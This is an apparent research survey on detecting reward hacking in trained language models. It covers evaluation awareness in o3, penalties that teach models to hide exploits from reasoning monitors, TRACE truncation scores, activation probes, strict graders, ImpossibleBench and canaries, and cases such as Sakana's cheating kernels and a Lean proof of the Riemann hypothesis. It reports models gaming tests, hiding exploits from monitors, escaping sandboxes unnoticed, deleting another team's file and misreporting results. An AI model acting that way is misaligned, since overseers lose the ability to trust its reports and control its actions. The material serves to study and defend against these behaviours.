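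This reasoning became more common in both alignment tests and tests of hard engineering work during a part of o3's training that aimed only at capability, before any safety training. Remarks that the task looked like an alignment test, a narrower category, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests but stayed at zero in the engineering tests.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one task the share of samples with remarks about evaluation climbed steadily while the reasoning's length hardly changed. Incentives seem to matter more. In one pair of tests, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that its score could block its release. Remarks about evaluation increased when a high score would block release, but not when a low score would.

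The model's behaviour changed too, as it began to search its environment for a grader that it assumed was there. Its reasoning can therefore show a designer that it is considering solutions the designer had not, possibly before it has found a loophole. For example, the designer might expect it to reason about sorting a list and find it reasoning about how somebody will check the list.

Reasoning about oversight would be a poor alarm by itself. Successful hacks stayed very rare while this reasoning spread, so most of the flagged transcripts can't have contained one. In a task where the model could lie to a safety board, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended near where it began, although reasoning about oversight had become much more common. Engineers would do better to use this reasoning to decide which environments to inspect.

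A search for "reward" or "grader" can miss reasoning about how the model's work is checked. During training, the model came to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever might be checking its work. Early on, these words were rare and more often had their ordinary meanings. OpenAI noticed the shift only through extensive manual review. A reader following instructions written at the start of a run could miss it.

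Later training made the model's reasoning about graders harder to interpret. Between the end of capability training and o3's release, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in a task with an incentive to falsify a log, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped mentioning the grader while still taking it into account. In the impossible coding task, reasoning about graders fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

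A different OpenAI model reasoned about the training process itself. OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* gives examples from reinforcement learning in which the model considered what its actions would teach future models. It sometimes avoided a behaviour for that reason, but at other times went ahead anyway. In some transcripts it asked for its output to be left out of training or to receive a negative reward. Such requests are a very clear warning to anyone reading the transcripts, provided that training doesn't teach the model to stop making them.

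### Penalising what the model writes

Baker and colleagues tried lowering the reward whenever a reader found an exploit in a model's reasoning. With light pressure, the models hacked less and solved more tasks properly. With heavier pressure, they still hacked at a significant rate but no longer revealed the intention in their reasoning, so the reader lost most of its value. The penalty depends on what the reader detects, so a model can avoid it either by dropping the exploit or by not mentioning it. If the exploit brings a large reward, the model loses less reward by not mentioning it.

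Google later saw the same effect by accident. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's report:

| | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features associated with hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
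| Share of hacks that the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% is a fall in the use of telltale words, though people often summarise it as a fall in openly discussed shortcuts. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. On that assumption, silent hacks increased fourfold, from 11 to 46, while discussed ones fell by only about 10%, from 89 to 80, so the model still discussed most of its hacks but used fewer of the telltale words. An engineer who tracked only those words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half when it had become more common.

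In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever set the reward, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop, although the comparison covers only two runs. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Even at the start of the run, the reasoning didn't mention 11.2% of the hacks, or about one in nine. A reader that relied entirely on the reasoning would have missed these, and the penalty couldn't explain why they went unmentioned.

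Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had already called the method promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their training decisions affect it. An accidental penalty is hard to rule out by policy, because engineers have to check which parts of a transcript each grader receives in every environment. A grader written for an older kind of model may take in the whole transcript.

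### Hard problems without written working

A model can also become harder to read without any penalty. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) tracks two quantities through training. One is how much a model can do without written reasoning, which matters because a model that doesn't need to write its steps down can leave them out. The other is controllability, or how well a model can shape its written reasoning on request, for example by avoiding a certain topic.

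A model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so an average of 3 bits per token gives a perplexity of 8. The main purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, so careful reward design alone can't prevent this effect. Some changes in architecture also improve ability without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI calls this ability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

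draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and wants every leading laboratory to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has done.

The AI Security Institute has tracked the same properties in pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model in the tests.

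For coding exploits, the 6 minutes may already have been enough. Ending a program with exit code 0 takes one line, and a model that has used the trick thousands of times in training hardly needs to plan it. Written reasoning is most revealing when the model can't work out a solution without it, so a reader can catch a long, elaborate hack more easily than a short, habitual one.

Controllability, or at least opinion about it, has changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found little controllability in any leading reasoning model. The institute's December results show that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting what they are told to omit, though they rarely keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, scores higher than all current ones, and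 that nobody knew because the benchmark didn't exist when Google released the model. All of these tests explicitly instruct the model, and the institute has no figures for how often models omit things in ordinary use.

Models may also write differently if they think someone is reading. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. When OpenAI told agents that a monitor was watching, the agents wrote noticeably less reasoning.

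If the reasoning becomes less informative, the reader has to rely more on actions, which was the weaker option in Baker and colleagues' study. The institute has since tested a monitor that checked only actions. It told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. For a newer model, identified only by the code name DERWENT, the figure was 32%.

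The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused as often in this sandbox as elsewhere, about 16% of the runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Escaping a simulation on instruction is also different from finding an exploit by chance in training. But in both cases, the reader has to recognise from the actions alone that something is wrong.

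Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. When the actions are also suspicious, a reader can notice the problem even if the reasoning doesn't reveal it.

### Training for readable reasoning

Some of the loss may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) add a stage after normal training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output, measured as mutual information. For example, if half of a model's programs alter the tests, reasoning that always shows which ones do carries at least 1 bit of information about the output, while reasoning that reads the same either way carries none about whether the program alters the tests.

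The reward involves no reader and no labels, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a monitor. The researchers tried this reward on three models whose reasoning had become less readable, including one trained against a monitor, and it restored most or all of the lost readability. It also made readers better at predicting unsafe replies from models that had not been degraded.

A designer who can predict a model's output may still miss a trick in it. If the reasoning contains a full draft of the program, anyone can predict the program exactly without knowing that the fake library in it is a trick. However, the researchers found that their gains went together with more faithful reasoning. The three restored models had become less readable for known reasons, but a laboratory that has damaged its model's reasoning by accident may not know there is anything to restore. It could run the extra stage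 anyway, because the method also helped undamaged models.

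## Detecting unexpected solutions without relying on written reasoning

A model can leave an exploit out of its written reasoning even if nobody penalises it for mentioning one. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models to write programs in an environment with known loopholes, then compared the confirmed hacks with the models' reasoning. The reasoning omitted the exploit or presented it as legitimate about 30% of the time for two Qwen models, and almost always for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that don't depend on the model describing what it did.

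### Cutting the reasoning short

A model that copies a leaked answer may still write a page of plausible working, but it doesn't need the page to earn the reward. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a detector on this difference and called it TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). It works as follows:

1. Take a reply and cut off its reasoning after a certain percentage of its length.
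2. Add the markers that close the reasoning and open the answer, which forces the model to answer at once.
3. Record the average proxy reward. In mathematics this comes from five sampled answers, and in code it is the share of tests that one answer passes.
4. Repeat this at other cut-off points and plot the reward against the percentage of reasoning kept.

If $\tilde R(p)$ is the average proxy reward when the model keeps the first fraction $p$ of its reasoning, the TRACE score is the area under that curve:

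$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \tilde R(p)\,dp.$$

Two invented replies show the difference. Both earn the full reward with their complete reasoning.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Copies a leaked answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |

Wang and colleagues assume that the model doesn't hack before reinforcement learning, so they flag a reply if it scores higher than that earlier model's average.

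The researchers tested TRACE on loopholes they had planted. In mathematics problems, the prompt gave the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. To find out which replies relied on it, they replaced it with a wrong number and checked whether the model then failed. In coding tasks, the prompt contained a solution, with instructions not to cheat and to admit any use of the solution.

They report F1, which combines the share of flags that are right (precision) with the share of hacks that the detector flags (recall):

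$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a monitor that read the model's reasoning. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor under 0.1. The monitors were much larger than the model they read, with 72 billion parameters in mathematics and 32 billion in code.

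F1 depends on how common hacks are. A detector that flagged every reply would score 0.67 if half of them were hacks and 0.46 if 30% were. The result in mathematics is excellent by either standard, but the score of 0.6 in code may be little better than flagging everything. Hacks are also much rarer early in a real run. A detector that catches 95% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of other replies has an F1 of 0.95 when half of the replies are hacks, but only 0.28 when one in 100 is, because most of its flags are then false alarms.

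TRACE also detected an exploit that was almost invisible in the reasoning. In a second version of the mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number. For a question about arranging seven books on a shelf, one trained model calculated 115,200 and then answered −115,200. The monitor did badly because the reasoning looked ordinary. But when TRACE forced models to answer early, those that had learned the exploit gave negative numbers and so still earned full marks.

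The TRACE score rose sharply only in the model that hacked. KL divergence from the original model and the length of the reasoning rose in much the same way in models trained with and without a loophole, so neither would have revealed the hacking.

Engineers can also use the score to find a loophole they don't know about. In one test, Wang and colleagues put leaked answers into about a quarter of the training problems, sorted the model's replies into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. It identified the problem ID as the loophole. When they sorted the replies by the monitor's verdicts instead, the comparison didn't reveal the loophole.

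### When the exploit is not easier than the task

TRACE relies on the exploit taking less reasoning than the task. If a model needs a lot of reasoning to find an exploit, or carries it out over many commands, a forced early answer won't earn the reward and the reply will look honest. For complicated exploits, Wang and colleagues suggest telling the model to finish its reasoning quickly instead of making it answer at once.

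Making the leaked answers harder to use, for example by replacing 12 with "3×3+3", slowed the models' learning of the exploit, but even with three steps of arithmetic they eventually earned nearly the full reward. A 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch the harder versions because the models had to write the arithmetic down, but the monitor missed simple copying. Reading the reasoning and cutting it short therefore work best on different exploits.

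The method is also unreliable if a model can guess the answer. With four options, random guessing earns an average reward of 0.25 at every cut-off, so even an honest reply starts with a high score. Wang and colleagues found that models relied less on their reasoning when trained on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles with a fixed set of possible answers.

An honest model can also get a high score if it keeps writing after it has found the answer. Comparing the trained and original models on questions without loopholes would show how much this habit has raised the score. If the original model already hacks, the threshold is too high, and engineers need to set it using examples they believe to be clean. One small model learned to skip its reasoning when it hacked, so there was no reasoning to cut short.

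Penalising high TRACE scores in training would probably teach a model to delay the exploit until the end of its reasoning. Wang and colleagues expect this but did not test it.

### Classifiers on internal activations

A network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it generates text, can also contain evidence of an exploit. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then passed both copies' activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as features of which only a few are active at once. For each monitored layer, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two copies apart.

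The classifiers assign each token a probability of hacking. The monitor averages these probabilities over the reply and over the layers, and flags the reply if the average is at least 0.5. The researchers trained further copies on mixtures of ordinary and hacking examples to test the monitor on models that were not used to train the classifiers. The table gives the monitor's F1 score, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers.

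| Hacking examples in the mixture | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. An alarm that used only the first part of the reasoning would suit Llama but might miss Qwen's hacks. Asking Llama and Falcon to reason before answering strengthened the signal in copies whose training data contained 5% or 10% hacking examples, but not in copies trained only on ordinary instructions.

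These models learned to hack by imitating examples, so the results may not carry over to a model that discovers an exploit through reinforcement learning. The classifiers may also have learned other differences between the two sets of training examples, such as style. Unlike TRACE, these classifiers need examples of hacking to train on, so there is less reason to trust them on an exploit unlike those examples.

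### A stricter grader outside the reward

Hu and colleagues graded every program twice. The training grader ran the tests with pytest, a common testing tool, in a folder where the model could place its own files. This setup allowed the three exploits that MacDiarmid and colleagues had studied at Anthropic: exiting early, using an object that equals anything, and adding a configuration file to alter the test report.

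The stricter grader called the program's main function directly in a separate process, on the same inputs, and compared the results as text. It treated an early exit as a failure because no result came back. An object coded to equal everything still had to match the expected text. The grader never loaded the configuration file.

The researchers trained four models on 1,461 hard programming tasks for 500 steps and used the stricter grader only for auditing. In one version, the instructions described the exploits. The pass rate under the training grader rose in all four models, while the pass rate under the stricter grader stayed near zero. Forbidding the exploits delayed and reduced their use but didn't prevent it. In the other version, the models had read documents about the testing software before training, and the instructions didn't mention hacking. A gap between the two pass rates appeared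 again in all four models, and the three exploits accounted for most of it.

Hu and colleagues confirm a hack only if the code contains one of the three exploits, passes the training grader and fails the stricter one. A gap alone isn't enough to show that a particular program is a hack, because a strict grader can reject a sound program for an unrelated reason. For example, a grader that compares text can reject 2.0 when the expected answer is 2. An exploit in the code isn't enough either, because that line may never run or the program may not need it.

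This rule misses exploits that pass both graders. The Qwen models sometimes passed the stricter grader, mainly by storing the expected answers, which worked because both graders used the same inputs. New inputs would expose stored answers, but they may add little if someone is already checking the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases and that held-out tests improved detection only minimally.

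The training grader can also create a false gap. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each exploit has its own vulnerable grader, and a secure grader provides the comparison. In one run, many of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts that passed because the vulnerable grader had too few tests. A widening gap is therefore a good reason to inspect programs, but its size is not a count of hacks.

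### Tasks that only an exploit can pass

Engineers can avoid most of this ambiguity with a task that has no legitimate solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. The "one-off" version altered one expected value, so that a test might require a function to return 3 when the correct answer is 2. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added a contradictory one. Models were told to follow the instructions rather than the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

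They also had to check that the tasks were impossible. For tasks based on real software projects, they ran the original correct solution and an unchanged program against the new tests. If either passed, they removed the task. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

GPT-5, a leading model at the time, cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks from software projects and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of one-off tasks that involved a single short program. Some models edited the tests. Others used less obvious methods, such as writing a program that counted how often the tests had called it and changed its answer accordingly. The pass rate includes such methods even if nobody anticipated them.

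These rates are very sensitive to the set-up:

- **Instructions:** on the short programs with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions. When the instructions told it to stop and report faulty tests, the figure was 1%.
- **A way out:** letting the model flag a software task for human attention reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%. It made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.
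- **Access to the tests:** hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made models worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from storing answers.
- **Repeated attempts:** allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

Impossible tasks also provide labelled examples of cheating for testing other detectors. Language-model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short programs but only 42–65% on software projects.

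The benchmark measures what a model does when honest work can't succeed, so its rates are probably higher than on ordinary tasks.

During training, engineers could mix a few easily exploited tasks into the regular evaluations. EleutherAI calls such tasks canaries and treats their effectiveness as an open question. A canary may not catch a model that has learned a different exploit from the one it offers. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% and Qwen fewer than 5%.

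If each canary independently has a 25% chance of catching a model, 20 canaries would catch it more than 99% of the time, but if the chance is 5%, they would catch it only 64% of the time. A team with a model like Qwen would need many more canaries, or canaries that cover more kinds of exploit. In EleutherAI's reinforcement-learning runs, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless their instructions asked for it, so EleutherAI had little hacking to test the idea on.

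*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in realistic command-line tasks so that a program can detect their use. Unlike impossible tasks, these tasks still have honest solutions, so they are closer to ordinary work. But the program can detect only the planted exploits.

### The newest models' low cheating rates

In December 2026, news outlets reported that some of the newest models cheat far less than others. These reports were based on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the average share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

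| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table could be due to chance. The gap between the first and last rows is much too large for that. Gray Swan also counts an agent as cheating if it reaches its goal by crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

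Some of the improvement may come from models recognising a test. In a quick and tentative experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave models an environment with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. A model that cheats less when told about a test may also cheat less when it works out for itself that it is being tested, in which case a canary would understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

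Fable 5.2 also misreported some of its solutions, giving figures slightly different from those in its code. When peralice skimmed these runs, Fable's account made the grader's accusations look mistaken, and only a closer look showed that the grader was right.

How often agents cheat also depends on their instructions and their teammates' behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone may therefore be a poor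 guide to how the same model behaves in a team.

### Forecasting when hacking will take over

Engineers may also want to know before a run starts when an exploit is likely to take over. *SimHack* is a simulator that forecasts this onset, the step at which half of all attempts hack. It doesn't simulate the network itself. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step, it draws a batch of attempts $B_t$ from the current table of probabilities $S_t$ and updates the table:

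$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The first term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and the second adds new ones, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacks on other problems more likely. The simulator learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from a few completed runs.

The researchers collected 325 runs, which took about 9,000 GPU hours. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then forecast the median onset of hacking under eight training recipes for a model with 4 billion. A recipe includes the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each one and the learning rate. The forecasts were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the target recipe. If hacking took over at step 200, these errors would be about 23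 and 47 steps.

A simulation can predict better than five real runs because runs of the same recipe can differ considerably by chance. This makes the median of five a noisy estimate, while the simulator generates 100 runs for each recipe. Its advantage was much smaller for early onsets, which matter most to an engineer who wants to stop in time. In predicting the step by which hacking would have taken over in a fifth of runs, the simulator had an error score of 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the five real runs.

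How often a model hacked before training poorly predicted the onset, and some models that hacked more at first reached it later. More attempts per problem could bring the onset forward, probably because the model then finds a rare exploit sooner. Starting with easy problems also tended to bring it forward. The researchers used the simulator to choose four other problem orders and trained with them. The onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the rate of correct programs written without hacking, measured before the onset, was 4.7% higher.

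The simulator needs a detector that already recognises the exploit. The experiments used two known loopholes. In one, the model could write its own test function, which the grader ran. In the other, it could store the answers to example tests shown in the prompt. For the first loophole, the detector counted a deliberately weak test function as a hack even if the program also passed the full tests. But a program that used an unrecognised trick to pass the full tests would count as correct, and the simulator would forecast the spread of that trick as progress.

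## Telling a good new solution from an exploit

When a solution that nobody foresaw gets a high score, the system may have discovered something or it may have found a loophole. The case for distrusting such a solution has four steps:

1. Designers check a proxy only on the kinds of solution they expect.
2. Optimisation selects solutions by their proxy score, whether or not the score is accurate.
3. An unexpected solution lies outside what the designers checked.
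4. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that it achieves the true objective.

Even if every step holds, the conclusion is only that designers learn little from the score. A designer who would have given the solution a 20% chance of working before seeing its score should still give it about 20% afterwards.

### Objections to each step

Designers can sometimes tell by reasoning, without trying examples, that a grader is valid for every possible solution. If the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, the grader only has to multiply, and 83 and 97 are right however the system found them. But a program that applies a valid rule can still have faults. The rules of five-in-a-row are clear, for example, but one evolved player won by crashing its opponents' software.

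The true objective may also include how the system found its answer. Wang and colleagues, who built TRACE, mention coding agents that looked up later versions of a software project, which already contained the fix they were supposed to write. A copied fix may work perfectly, so testing the program would not reveal the copying.

Selection by score is harmless if the search never finds an exploit. In 2026, people found several bugs in the checkers for Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked. This is less reassuring for a long training run, because in ten million attempts a model will find a one-in-a-million exploit about ten times, and each reward makes the model more likely to use it again.

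The third step equates "unexpected" with "unchecked". A sorting program with variables named after rivers is unexpected, but the names don't affect how well the tests measure whether it sorts correctly. A stored table of answers surprises nobody, yet passing the tests is no evidence that it can sort other inputs. The step holds only if the solution is unusual in a way that affects the grader's accuracy.

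As for the conclusion, surprise is a reason for extra suspicion only if exploits are unexpected more often than good solutions are. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{unexpected})}{P(\text{good} \mid \text{unexpected})} = \frac{P(\text{exploit})}{P(\text{good})} \times \frac{P(\text{unexpected} \mid \text{exploit})}{P(\text{unexpected} \mid \text{good})}.$$

Suppose that designers foresee half of all exploits. On a routine task, they might also foresee 90% of the good solutions, so surprise multiplies the odds that a solution is an exploit by 0.5/0.1 = 5. On a problem that nobody has solved, they foresee none of the good solutions, so surprise multiplies those odds by 0.5/1 = 0.5, which is slight evidence in the solution's favour.

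### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the experts. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, told Google Arts & Culture that no experienced player would have made the move, and that AlphaGo's own calculations gave a one in 10,000 chance of a human player choosing it. That probability corresponds to a surprisal of 13.3 bits. AlphaGo won the game, and according to Google DeepMind, the move convinced Lee that the program was creative.

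AlphaGo used one neural network, first trained on expert games, to suggest moves and another to predict the winner. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that a move people were so unlikely to play must have had a very high estimated value to be chosen. That estimate combined the second network's prediction with the results of quickly playing the game out to the end.

AlphaGo's prediction of the winner was a proxy, and it could have been wrong about a strange move. But the network behind it had learned from games AlphaGo played against itself, so a move that was rare among people may not have been rare in its training. Playing the game out also gave a partly separate check, since the rules of Go determine the winner. The third step of the argument was therefore doubtful here, even though the move was highly unexpected.

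### A speed-up of about 100 times

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. A grader checked that each kernel gave the right output and measured how fast it ran. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company claimed kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code.

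Sakana publicly released an archive of kernels that its report (corresponding author Lange) called "verified". Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they were cheating. Sakana then admitted that some kernels had bypassed the correctness check through a flaw in how the grader handled memory.

Kernel graders are prone to this kind of flaw. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a set of kernel-writing tasks, lists kernels that do nothing as a common exploit. They can pass because the grader reads the output from memory that may still hold the correct answer. A designer who assumes that every kernel writes its own output has no reason to clear that memory first.

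Before anyone opened the files, the fastest kernels resembled move 37 in that they were far from what people would have produced and scored extremely well. The two cases differed in how reliable the scoring was, not in how surprising the results were. Go's rules give the right winner for any legal game, while Sakana's grader was right only about kernels that did some work.

The kernels' scores could also have been compared with a physical limit, and the Scaling Intelligence Lab gives a guideline for judging whether a claimed speed makes sense. Suppose a task requires a chip to read 4 gigabytes and write another 4, and the chip can move 2,000 gigabytes a second. A kernel that does the whole task needs at least 4 milliseconds. If the standard code takes 10 milliseconds, the largest possible speed-up is 2.5 times, so a kernel that seems 100 times as fast must have skipped part of the task. This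 check doesn't depend on anyone's expectations about how the kernel would work.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns a function closely tied to the prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that one week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* counts the proof among the biggest achievements, "or should we say shocks", of AI-assisted mathematics.

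Alpöge published the proof in Lean instead of English. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that it has 17 million lines, which is likely more Lean than people have ever written. The proof's length and unfamiliarity hardly affect whether the grader accepts it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer does this step by step, and it accepts any valid step, even one that nobody would have thought of.

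*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how mathematicians and programmers confirmed within a day that the proof is correct. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it, and two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved exactly matches the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

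That last comparison tests whether the formal statement matches what people meant, which is the one thing a proof checker can't settle. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a botched version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. Since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, the botched statement is false, and Lean would reject any attempt to prove it.

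A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made one deliberately. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the equality with a subtraction. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the altered statement for every even number from 6 upwards. Six checkers accepted the proof. In an audit of 999,998 even numbers, the pair added up to only one of them, 6.

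The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement was already in Mathlib. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond what Mathlib contains. A person has to read such definitions before a proof that relies on them deserves much trust. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

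A correct formal proof also doesn't show that the accompanying argument in English is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written one. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument until the Lean version compiles. The theorem is then proved, but the written argument could still contain a gap.

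### How often a flag is right

In training, a designer faces thousands of attempts instead of one famous result, and most of the unusual ones are harmless. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 is an exploit, and that a surprise detector flags 90% of exploits and 5% of everything else. The chance that a flagged attempt is an exploit is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.05} = 0.018.$$

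Fewer than 2% of the flags are right. Among 100,000 attempts the detector finds 90 of the 100 exploits, along with 4,995 other attempts. A second check on the flagged attempts can improve this greatly or hardly at all:

| Checks that an attempt has to set off | Exploits | Other attempts | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise detector only | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Also an independent check with the same error rates | 81 | 250 | 24% |
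| Also a check that repeats 80% of the detector's false alarms | 81 | 3,996 | 2.0% |
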